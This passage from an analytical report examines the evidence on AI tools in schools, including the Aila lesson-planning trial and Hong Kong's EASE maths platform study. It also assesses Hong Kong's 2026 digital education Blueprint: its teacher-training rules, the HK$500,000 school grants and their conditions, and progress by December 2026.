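Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning teachers to groups by chance and comparing the groups. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial involving 464 teachers in 108 English primary schools in autumn 2025. The foundation, a charity that funds trials in education, paid independent researchers to evaluate Aila, an AI lesson planner made by Oak National Academy. The researchers encouraged one group to use Aila and told the other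 not to, though the second group could still use other AI tools.

The Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on lesson planning and preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for the other group, a saving of about 49 minutes, or roughly a quarter. In an earlier trial of ChatGPT, teachers using it spent 31 per cent less time on planning than a group asked not to use any AI. The saving in the Aila trial may be smaller partly because some teachers in its comparison group were also using AI.

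| Evidence | Who took part | Main result on time |
|---|---|---|
| Education University of Hong Kong survey | Staff at about 163 schools | Teachers expected AI to save time on administration |
| YouGov survey for Bett | 1,033 British teachers | 35% of users worked fewer hours |
| Trial of Aila | 464 teachers in English primary schools | 49 minutes a week less on lesson preparation |
| Earlier trial of ChatGPT | Teachers in England | 31% less time on lesson planning |

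The trials and the YouGov survey are easy to reconcile. Forty-nine minutes is less than 2 per cent of a 50-hour working week, and other work can quickly fill that time. About 19 per cent of teachers in the Aila group never used it, and fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their planning and teaching. New teachers and those less sure of their subject knowledge were more likely to save time, while many experienced teachers preferred to adapt lessons they already had.

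Use also fell during both ten-week trials, so the average saving may be smaller after a year. Better tools might increase it, as AI has improved quickly since 2025. Becky Francis, the foundation's chief executive, concluded that AI can save preparation time without harming quality, but that providing tools is not enough to sustain their use. Hong Kong schools deciding what to buy should probably plan for teachers to lose interest after the first few weeks.

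Neither trial tested AI on the paperwork that Hong Kong's teachers hope to reduce. Letters and minutes follow a standard form, and the writer usually knows exactly what they should contain, so AI may save more time on them than on lesson plans. It may save less if a school already has good templates.

### The trial of EASE

EASE, short for Efficient Adaptive System for Education, is an online mathematics platform that the Education University of Hong Kong has been developing since 2024. It sets and marks exercises, analyses mistakes, and gives harder questions to pupils who do well and easier ones to those who struggle. Teachers can ask its AI to summarise how the class and individual pupils are doing. Yan Zi, who heads the university's curriculum and instruction department, leads the project, which has public research funding.

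In August 2026, EdUHK (2026) announced the first results of a study that began in June 2025 with 2,200 pupils at ten secondary and six primary schools. The principal and deputy head of mathematics of one of these schools, ELCHK Lutheran Secondary School, joined Yan at the press conference. The university said EASE "significantly enhances academic performance". The figures it released come from a smaller "focus group" in the first half of 2026 and compare pupils who used EASE at least eight times a month with those who used it three times.

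| Measure | Frequent users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Homework submitted | 70% | About 30% |
| Voluntary exercises completed, on average | About 456 | 2 |
| Proactive correction of mistakes | 43% | About 9–22% |
| Correct answers in the early stage | 50–54% | 50–54% |
| Correct answers after 12 weeks | 72% on voluntary exercises, 82% on homework | Little change |
| Error when predicting their own homework scores | 22% | About 30% |

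The university gave the early score for the focus group as a whole. The range for light users' corrections comes from its statement that frequent users corrected mistakes "two to five times more often". It is unclear whether the 43 per cent is a share of pupils or of mistakes.

Frequent users' share of correct answers rose by 18 to 22 percentage points on voluntary exercises and by 28 to 32 points on homework. But the pupils appear to have decided for themselves how often to use EASE, and those who choose to do extra mathematics probably differ from those who don't. They may be more motivated, have more help from their parents or attend a tutoring centre, any of which could raise their scores without EASE.

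An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose a platform has no effect. Of 100 pupils, 50 are keen and improve by 20 points through their ordinary lessons, while the other 50 do not improve. If 40 of the keen pupils and 5 of the others become frequent users, the frequent users will improve by an average of about 18 points and the light users by about 4, so the platform will appear to raise scores by about 14 points.

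Success with EASE could also lead pupils to use it more. A pupil who gets most answers right may enjoy it and return, while one who keeps failing may give up and become a "light user". If the university's range applies to both groups, they had similar scores at the start, which makes it less likely that the frequent users were simply better at mathematics, but they may still have been more motivated.

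Some of the other measures come close to measuring use, because pupils who log on more often will almost inevitably complete more exercises and have more chances to correct mistakes. Yan said that better scores were only a by-product and that the deeper value lay in good learning habits. The figures on exercises show that some pupils practised a great deal on EASE, but they don't show that EASE gave them the habit or that they would keep it up on paper.

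Scores on a platform that changes the difficulty are also hard to interpret. The percentage of correct answers may understate progress if improving pupils get harder questions, or overstate it if frequent users have seen many similar questions before. The best check would be to give every pupil the same written test before and after, with questions nobody had practised on EASE. The university does not report such a test, although it may have given one.

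The Hong Kong Commercial Daily's account of the announcement, *教大自研AI學習平台以「因材施教」評估模式* (2026), adds that regular users achieved higher results and made more progress than pupils who never used EASE. That comparison would be more useful, but the newspaper gives no figures for it, and non-users could differ from regular users in all the same ways. The university also doesn't say how many pupils were in the focus group or how many of them used EASE frequently. If only one in ten did, even a large benefit for those pupils would raise the average only slightly.

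The university developed EASE, ran the study and announced the results, whereas the English trial of Aila had independent evaluators. A developer can still do careful research, and Yan's team specialises in educational assessment. But the team had many choices to make about which pupils to compare and which results to publish, and outside evaluators would have less reason to prefer the choices that made EASE look good.

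EASE may well help pupils, since regular practice with quick feedback is a sensible way to learn mathematics. To measure the benefit, the team could randomly choose which classes start using it in September and which in February, and give them all the same test in January. Every class would eventually get the platform, and keen and reluctant pupils would be spread fairly evenly between the two groups. The team could also record how long teachers spend on marking. Yan said in a March 2026 talk that EASE aimed to reduce teachers' workload, according to an abstract published by EdUHK, but the August announcement gives no figures on workload.

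### How separate platforms scatter pupils' records

何 and colleagues argue that most schools can't tell whether AI helps because their records are in too many places. Their August 2026 report includes at least 200,000 pieces of student work from Essai, an education technology company. All of the 80 or more schools they visited used AI to some degree, but they chose the schools by hand, mostly from a few sponsoring bodies, so this does not show that every school in the city uses AI.

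A pupil might write essays on one platform, practise spoken English on another, do mathematics on a third and ask questions of a class chatbot on a fourth. Even if every platform works well, the teacher then sees only part of the pupil's work at a time. Transferring the data does not solve this if the platforms describe it differently. One might label an English mistake "grammar", while another distinguishes between tenses, articles and subject-verb agreement. A teacher who combined the two sets of data could not tell whether the pupil's tenses were improving.

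Records may also disappear when a pupil changes school, a contract ends or a company closes. The institute found a few schools that tracked whether their tools worked. A primary school serving poorer families followed classes with weak writing skills before and after they started using AI. A secondary school used AI to analyse students' learning, then reorganised work so that teachers spent less time on repetitive tasks and more on helping individual students.

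The researchers acknowledge that they interviewed mainly principals and managers, and that their evidence on learning consists of individual cases and principals' impressions, with no control group. They say a comparison using platform data is still under way. Their study is therefore better evidence of how schools store data than of whether AI improves learning.

They propose to tackle the problem in three steps:

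1. Schools would ask suppliers ten sets of questions before buying a platform, covering matters such as what data it collects, where it stores them and whether the school can export everything in a usable format.
2. Sponsoring bodies would write standard contracts for their schools. This could reach many schools quickly, because about a fifth of the sponsoring bodies run about two-thirds of the schools.
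3. Schools, universities and professional bodies would set up a voluntary scheme to certify products, similar to one in Australia.

They also want the government to publish a data dictionary, a shared list of definitions and formats, so that "grammar mistake" means the same thing on every platform. They reject a central system like Singapore's because Hong Kong's schools are used to choosing their own tools and some have already developed good ones. The IT team at one school, C.Y. Ma, built a platform that brings together the AI materials for every subject. This may solve the problem within that school, but most schools lack staff who could build such a platform, and its records may still be hard to transfer when a pupil leaves.

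Joining up records also puts privacy at risk. A detailed record kept from primary school to the end of secondary school could reveal a good deal about a child's health, family and early failures. A new teacher might expect little from a pupil because of mistakes made years before. To reduce these risks, the institute recommends controlling how suppliers use the data. Its checklist covers encryption, deletion, advertising and whether parents can opt out, and the institute advises schools to make sure suppliers do not train AI on pupils' data by default.

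These safeguards would help, but data protection rules generally favour collecting as little as possible, and the institute wants platforms to record learning in enough detail to compare it across schools. A reasonable compromise might be to pass on a short summary when a pupil changes school and delete the individual answers. The scheme would also be voluntary, so it would work only if enough schools refused to buy from companies that did not cooperate.

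Linked records would not be enough to show whether AI helps. EASE keeps detailed records of exercises, mistakes and progress in one place, but its developers still can't separate the effect of the platform from that of motivation. One item on the institute's checklist is whether a supplier's evidence comes from its internal usage data, an outside evaluation or a controlled study. The published evidence for EASE comes from internal usage data.

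Schools' own reviews often lack a comparison too. Ho Lap College's *ai education* asks each department to report every year which AI tools it used, what changes it observed in learning or teaching, and what students thought. This is more than many schools do, and it could help the college drop unpopular tools. But pupils normally improve over a year, so a department that sees better work in June than in September can't tell how much of this came from AI.

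A school could learn more by giving two similar classes the same paper test after only one of them has used the AI tool. This would not require connecting any platforms, but a single school could detect only a large effect. If scores typically vary by about 15 points around the average (the standard deviation) and each class has 30 pupils, chance alone would make the class averages differ by up to about 8 points in 19 out of 20 such comparisons. If 20 schools with the same sponsoring body ran the test and pooled their results, that margin would fall to about 2 points, or somewhat more because pupils in the same class share a teacher.

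## The government's plan, money and training for AI in schools

Schools that were putting off AI said they were short of AI talent, manpower and money. The government's plan offers them a lot of money and training but very little extra staff time, and meeting the funding conditions will take up some of the staff time they already have.

### What schools and teachers must do

The Curriculum Development Council, which advises the government on what schools teach, drew up the Blueprint for the Education Bureau and released it on 17 June 2026. Many of its measures continue existing work, but the rules on training, planning and inspection are new.

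Hong Kong's teachers must complete 150 hours of professional development every three years. From the 2026/27 school year, they must spend at least 30 of those hours on digital education, which includes AI. The total does not rise, so other subjects will lose up to a fifth of the time. Chen (2026) reported that the Education Bureau, universities, professional organisations and sponsoring bodies may all provide the training. Schools may also run their own, which is convenient but could make the quality uneven. Trainee teachers will have to pass assessments in digital education as part of their courses.

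Secretary for Education Christine Choi Yuk-lin explained the rule three days after the launch. She cited international research showing that improper use of AI affects how students learn, and said teachers must judge what suits each subject and age group, according to 香港中通社's *香港要求教師每三年完成30小時AI培訓* (2026). The South China Morning Post editorial *Time for Hong Kong teachers to be trained in digital education* (2026) also supported the training, because many students were already using AI for homework.

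Every publicly funded school must include digital education in its plans during 2026/27. *HK unveils AI-focused digital education blueprint* (Gang, 2026) reports that the council's chairwoman, Isabella Poon Wai-yin, expected clear timelines and strategies. Under the Blueprint, schools are also to build AI into learning activities and assessment tasks in every subject. This is much more demanding than including digital education in a plan, especially in subjects such as music, where fewer than half of teachers used AI in class. The bureau is updating its curriculum documents in stages over 2026/27 and 2027/28, so some teachers may have to start before the new advice for their subject appears.

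The bureau's staff will visit schools in 2026/27 to review their progress and collect good examples. Inspections of digital education will follow in 2027/28. Choi told a Legislative Council panel in July that the first phase would focus on schools' planning and how well they used their AI grants, The Standard reported.

### How far the training will go

The bureau has promised an average of at least 50,000 training places a year for three years. If publicly funded schools average 50 teachers each, they have about 49,000 teachers in total, and each teacher could take roughly three places over the three years. Those places would have to last about ten hours each to cover the 30 hours. If they averaged three hours, the bureau would provide only about nine of the 30 hours, leaving schools and other organisations to provide the rest.

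The training comes in three kinds: "AI Literacy" for all teachers, "AI + Subjects" for teaching particular subjects, and "AI Leadership" for principals and the teachers who coordinate digital education. A school that is putting off using AI probably needs the last two most, because its teachers may already know how to use a chatbot.

China Daily (2026) reported that another project, launched in March, aimed to train about 2,200 teachers and support more than 11,000 parents. The Education Bureau also has a team of experienced serving teachers, the Digital Education Centre of Excellence, who demonstrate lessons and observe other teachers' lessons. This may help a nervous teacher more than another lecture would, but the team members also have their own classes to teach.

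In 2026/27 the bureau plans to give about 300 schools, or about 31 per cent of those publicly funded, direct support with AI-assisted teaching. If 40 per cent of publicly funded schools were delaying, as in the Education University survey, there would be about 390 of them, so at least 90 would miss out even if they had priority, which the Blueprint does not give them. The Blueprint describes the support as building communities, compiling examples and showcasing achievements, which sounds better suited to schools that already have achievements to share. The bureau could help the delaying schools more by reserving some places for those with no AI coordinator.

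### The AI assistant for teachers

Hong Kong Education City, a government-owned company that runs an education website, is setting up a large language model for the city's schools. Teachers will use it through an "AI Assistant" for each subject. The bureau has been piloting the science version in 2026 to help teachers plan lessons and write assignments and test questions. The company plans to extend it to more subjects from 2026/27.

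A local assistant could save teachers from explaining the Hong Kong curriculum to a chatbot every time they want a worksheet. It could also give small schools a tool they don't have to choose, buy or maintain. But it will compete with tools that teachers already know well, such as Poe. Commercial chatbots improve quickly, and teachers will probably ignore the assistant if its answers are noticeably worse, even if they fit the curriculum better.

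### What the HK$500,000 grant can buy

The government has set aside HK$2 billion in the Quality Education Fund for digital education. About HK$500 million of this pays for a one-off grant of HK$500,000 to each publicly funded school. At that rate, 982 schools would receive a total of HK$491 million.

Every school gets the same amount, so smaller schools get more per student. An average special school with 150 students receives about HK$3,300 per student, while an average secondary school with 680 receives about HK$740. This makes some sense because a small school has to do much the same planning as a large one.

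The rules are in a circular sent to schools in December 2025, the Education Bureau's *AI for Empowering Learning and Teaching Funding Programme* (2025).

| Expense | Does the grant cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI software, platforms and teaching resources | Yes |
| AI hardware, such as robot kits and computers | Yes |
| A language model built for the school, by an outside company or in-house | Yes |
| Students' AI activities, in or outside school | Yes |
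| Courses, seminars and workshops for teachers or parents | No |
| Renovations, food and publicity | No |
| Anything irrelevant to learning and teaching | No |
| Salaries or substitute teachers | Not listed |

The circular does not expressly forbid spending the money on staff, but schools "must" use it for the permitted tools, services and student activities. They therefore apparently cannot use it to hire a new AI coordinator, or a substitute to cover classes while a teacher learns to use AI. They can pay for outside labour as part of a technical project, such as a company's work on a language model.

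Schools cannot use the grant to pay for teachers' courses. Gang's report describes it as money for planning AI measures and organising teacher training, but this probably combines two separate parts of the government's support. The Quality Education Fund's HK$100,000 grant for junior secondary science does support teacher training, according to The Standard's *New grants aim to bring artificial intelligence into everyday teaching*.

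The grant is also poorly suited to administrative work. A chatbot licence bought for lessons might help with letters to parents too, but software that only transcribes staff meetings would be hard to justify as relevant to teaching. For administrative work, the Blueprint mainly encourages schools to experiment and share what they learn, which is a weak response to the Education University's call for more practical help.

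Schools may not spend the whole grant on a single item or area, or on a small number of students. The rule should stop a school from spending it all on an expensive robot for its computer club. It could also lead a school to buy several products when one good platform would be enough, which would scatter students' learning records further.

### When the money arrived

Schools had until 28 February 2026 to apply for the grant. The Hong Kong government said they would generally receive the money by 30 June, and it seems to have met that date. Gang reported that the bureau paid the grant on 17 June, the day of the launch, and RTHK (2026) reported on 25 June that the bureau had provided it.

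The Education University's researchers collected their questionnaires in May and June, so many staff probably answered before their school had the money. Some of the schools that blamed limited funding may have been waiting for a payment they knew was coming. If the researchers repeated the survey now, fewer schools might cite a lack of money, and the researchers could see whether shortages of people had become the main obstacle.

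The programme covers three school years, from 2025/26 to 2027/28, but the money arrived near the end of the first. Schools have until 31 August 2028 to spend it, about 26 months from the end of June 2026, and must return whatever is left.

This creates a problem for anything with a yearly fee. Suppose a school spends HK$200,000 a year on subscriptions in 2026/27 and 2027/28, and the other HK$100,000 on equipment and student activities. In September 2028 it will need to find another HK$200,000 or stop using the subscriptions. Buying robot kits avoids the yearly bill, but they may go unused if nobody has time to plan lessons with them.

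The government has about HK$1.5 billion of the HK$2 billion left, enough for three more grants of the same size, though it could spend the money on other things. The Quality Education Fund also pays for publicly funded schools to spend three years using the learning platforms it helped develop, and schools can apply to it for separate projects. The Education Bureau's *Quality Education Fund Funding Programmes* (2026), a circular dated 26 June, draws attention to the fund's programmes for 2026/27. Applying takes time, and the schools with the fewest staff to write applications may need the money most.

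### How well the plan answers the schools' reasons for delay

| Reason for delay | Main help on offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent | At least 50,000 training places a year, direct support for about 300 schools | Training may not produce someone able to lead a whole school |
| Manpower | AI assistant, existing grant for technical staff | Little help with teachers' time |
| Money | HK$500,000 per school, sponsored platforms | The grant ends in August 2028 |

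The help with manpower is the weakest of these. Schools already receive a recurrent Information Technology Staffing Support Grant, which they can use to employ technicians or buy technical services. A technician can free a computing teacher from setting up accounts and fixing the network, but usually cannot teach a history class or show the history teacher how to use AI well. A school whose main problem is full timetables still needs more teachers, fewer lessons or cuts elsewhere.

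The required training falls within the existing 150 hours, so it adds less to teachers' workload than it might seem. Even if all 30 hours were extra, a teacher who saved about 49 minutes a week, the rate found in the English trial of Aila, would recover them in about 37 working weeks. This assumes that teachers save time only because of the training and that they keep using the tool.

The conditions attached to the grant are a clearer addition. By the end of the programme, each school must:

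- include the development of AI-empowered education in its plans;
- use AI in teaching at least three subjects, at two or more levels in each, and produce at least six teaching examples or sets of resources;
- hold at least three open classes or demonstrations, in three different subjects;
- hold at least three sessions to share experience; and
- arrange at least two student activities on AI.

The guidelines also list sharing sessions as an example of publicity that the grant cannot pay for, so schools will have to cover any expenses from other funds. Schools must also keep separate accounts, keep receipts for at least seven years and submit two reports. If a school fails to complete its tasks or submit the reports, the bureau may take back the whole grant.

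The work would take roughly 153 hours over two years, assuming 8 hours for each teaching example, 10 for each open class, 5 for each sharing session, 10 for each student activity, and another 40 in total for buying, accounts and reports. Divided among 50 teachers, that is only about three hours each. If one coordinator does it all, it is nearly two hours every working week. Schools that are delaying their use of AI are short of AI talent, so they are more likely to rely on one coordinator.

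Some of this work is worth doing, and teachers may learn more from preparing an open class than from attending a course. The bureau could still reduce the burden by letting schools under the same sponsoring body produce examples together, or by counting preparation time towards teachers' 30 training hours.

### Whether schools have enough guidance

Victor Kwok and Rainbow Lam of Our Hong Kong Foundation welcomed the Blueprint in July but wanted a teaching framework, case studies and closer collaboration between officials, researchers, school leaders and teachers. They acknowledged that the Blueprint already had a framework for teaching with AI and plans for a shared platform. They mainly wanted it followed by a revision of every subject's curriculum, with AI literacy among the learning objectives and support for teachers to use AI where it deepens thinking or improves practice. They warned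 that simply urging busy teachers to use more AI could lead to "token gestures or quiet resistance".

The grant conditions make token gestures quite likely. A school can meet the conditions by having three willing teachers each give an open class while everyone else carries on as before. In the interim report, schools state how much they have spent on each type of item and whether they have completed each task. This information would not show whether students learned more.

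There should soon be plenty of case studies. If all 982 publicly funded schools produce six teaching examples each, there will be nearly 5,900, along with more than 2,900 open classes. A mathematics teacher looking for one good lesson on fractions would have far too many examples to read. The bureau could make the collection much more useful by picking a few dozen promising lessons, testing them in ordinary classes at other schools and publishing the failures as well as the successes. It plans to publish a collection of school examples in 2026/27, but these will come from the junior secondary science scheme, where teachers already have more support than most.

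The Blueprint suggests setting up teacher groups within a sponsoring body or district, and networks across schools. These could help a small school that has nobody to lead its work on AI, if a teacher from a stronger school has time to visit. Large sponsoring bodies can arrange this among their own schools, but a school whose sponsoring body runs only one or two will have to find help outside it.

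At the July panel, Tang Fei, who represents the education sector in the legislature, said the timetable was relatively tight and schools were concerned about how inspectors would judge digital education in real lessons. He asked the bureau to arrange small-group training or demonstration lessons as soon as possible. Choi replied that a good lesson depends on what students learn, how they learn it and whether they meet the objectives, whatever method the teacher uses.

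Her answer should reassure teachers who fear being marked down for a good lesson without a chatbot. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy, since the government has told schools to build AI into every subject and promised to inspect their progress. A school could reasonably think it safer to show inspectors plenty of AI. The bureau could resolve this by publishing a few inspection reports as examples, including one that praises a teacher for deciding not to use AI.

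### The worry about screen time

The Blueprint lists prolonged use of digital tools as a challenge, warning that students who spend long periods on devices without self-discipline may develop problems with their eyesight, emotional well-being and social relationships. Yiu (2026) reports in *Education chief says students must master technology, not be disconnected from it* that some people want schools to restrict devices for this reason, and that Hong Kong's approach runs against an international trend towards limiting technology in schools.

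Choi rejected a ban in that interview, arguing that students would still use technology at home and would never learn to handle it properly if schools forbade it. She also said technology would not replace teachers or independent learning. In September she told teachers that no algorithm could replace their emotional connection with students or their role in passing on values, according to METROHK's *蔡若蓮：教師推動AI教學 勿忘立德樹人* (2026).

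This is a good argument against banning technology, but a weaker one against limiting it. A school could teach 15-year-olds to use a chatbot while keeping seven-year-olds off screens for most of the day. The bureau's framework introduces the youngest pupils to AI through unplugged activities, so the two sides may disagree less than the talk of bans suggests. They probably differ more over older primary pupils, who could do a fractions exercise as well on paper as on a tablet.

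The government is also moving some tests onto screens. For Primary 6 pupils, schools can already choose a digital version of the Territory-wide System Assessment, which tests Chinese, English and mathematics. The government expects to use the digital version for Primary 3, Primary 6 and Secondary 3 by 2031. The tests take little time, but schools may add hours of practice on screens so that pupils don't lose marks because they type slowly or find the layout unfamiliar.

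The Department of Health is due to update its guidelines on how social media affects children's mental health, and the bureau expects to brief schools on them during 2026/27. The guidelines may help parents and teachers, but social media is only part of the problem. The bureau could also ask schools to estimate how long each year group spends on devices in lessons and homework. Without those figures, neither side can tell whether the push for AI is adding to screen time or just replacing older software.

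### Progress by December 2026

The government has carried out the quickest parts of the plan, which were mostly publishing documents and paying grants. The parts that depend on teachers and schools have had little time to produce results, because the new school year began only in September.

| Measure | Deadline or period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, AI literacy framework and teachers' guide | 2025/26 | Published in June |
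| HK$500,000 grant | Payment by 30 June 2026 | Paid in June |
| 30 hours of training per teacher | Three-year cycles, from 2026/27 | In force |
| Digital education in school plans | 2026/27 | Required by a circular in August |
| Direct support for about 300 schools | 2026/27 | Due this school year |
| AI assistant in more subjects | From 2026/27 | Science pilot in 2026, other subjects to follow |
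| Interim report on the grant | 30 September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Inspections | 2027/28 | Not yet due |
| Last day to spend the grant | 31 August 2028 | About 21 months away |

The bureau does not appear to have published how many training places teachers have taken, how many of the 300 schools it has begun to support or how much of the grant schools have spent.

The Chief Executive, John Lee Ka-chiu, gave his annual Policy Address on 16 September. The Hong Kong government's *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026), a summary of the address's technology measures, lists more than 200 AI training courses and activities for the public by early 2028. It also promises stronger protection for under-age users and guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These could affect schools, since students use chatbots at home and agents could complete whole online assignments for them. The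 summary announces no new grant or staff for schools, but it does not cover the education measures.

The government has also made students' AI literacy a priority for the next five years, according to *香港青年人工智能素養指數 中學生具 AI 應用能力、倫理基礎 學者給全民 AI 四大建議* (Lawton, 2026). The article covers the first Hong Kong youth AI literacy index, which a marketing trade body and a policy institute released in late September. Secondary students did fairly well overall but were clearly weaker in "AI creativity". Repeating the index regularly with the same questions and a similar mix of schools would show whether students' skills were changing, but it could not separate the effect of the Blueprint from what students learn at home.

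Schools' own websites may provide better evidence sooner. Each school must post its annual plan, including how it intends to use the grant, and later a report on what it spent. Without sending out another questionnaire, researchers could read the plans of 100 randomly chosen schools and count how many schools name a person responsible for AI, set aside time for that person and explain how they will judge whether students have benefited.
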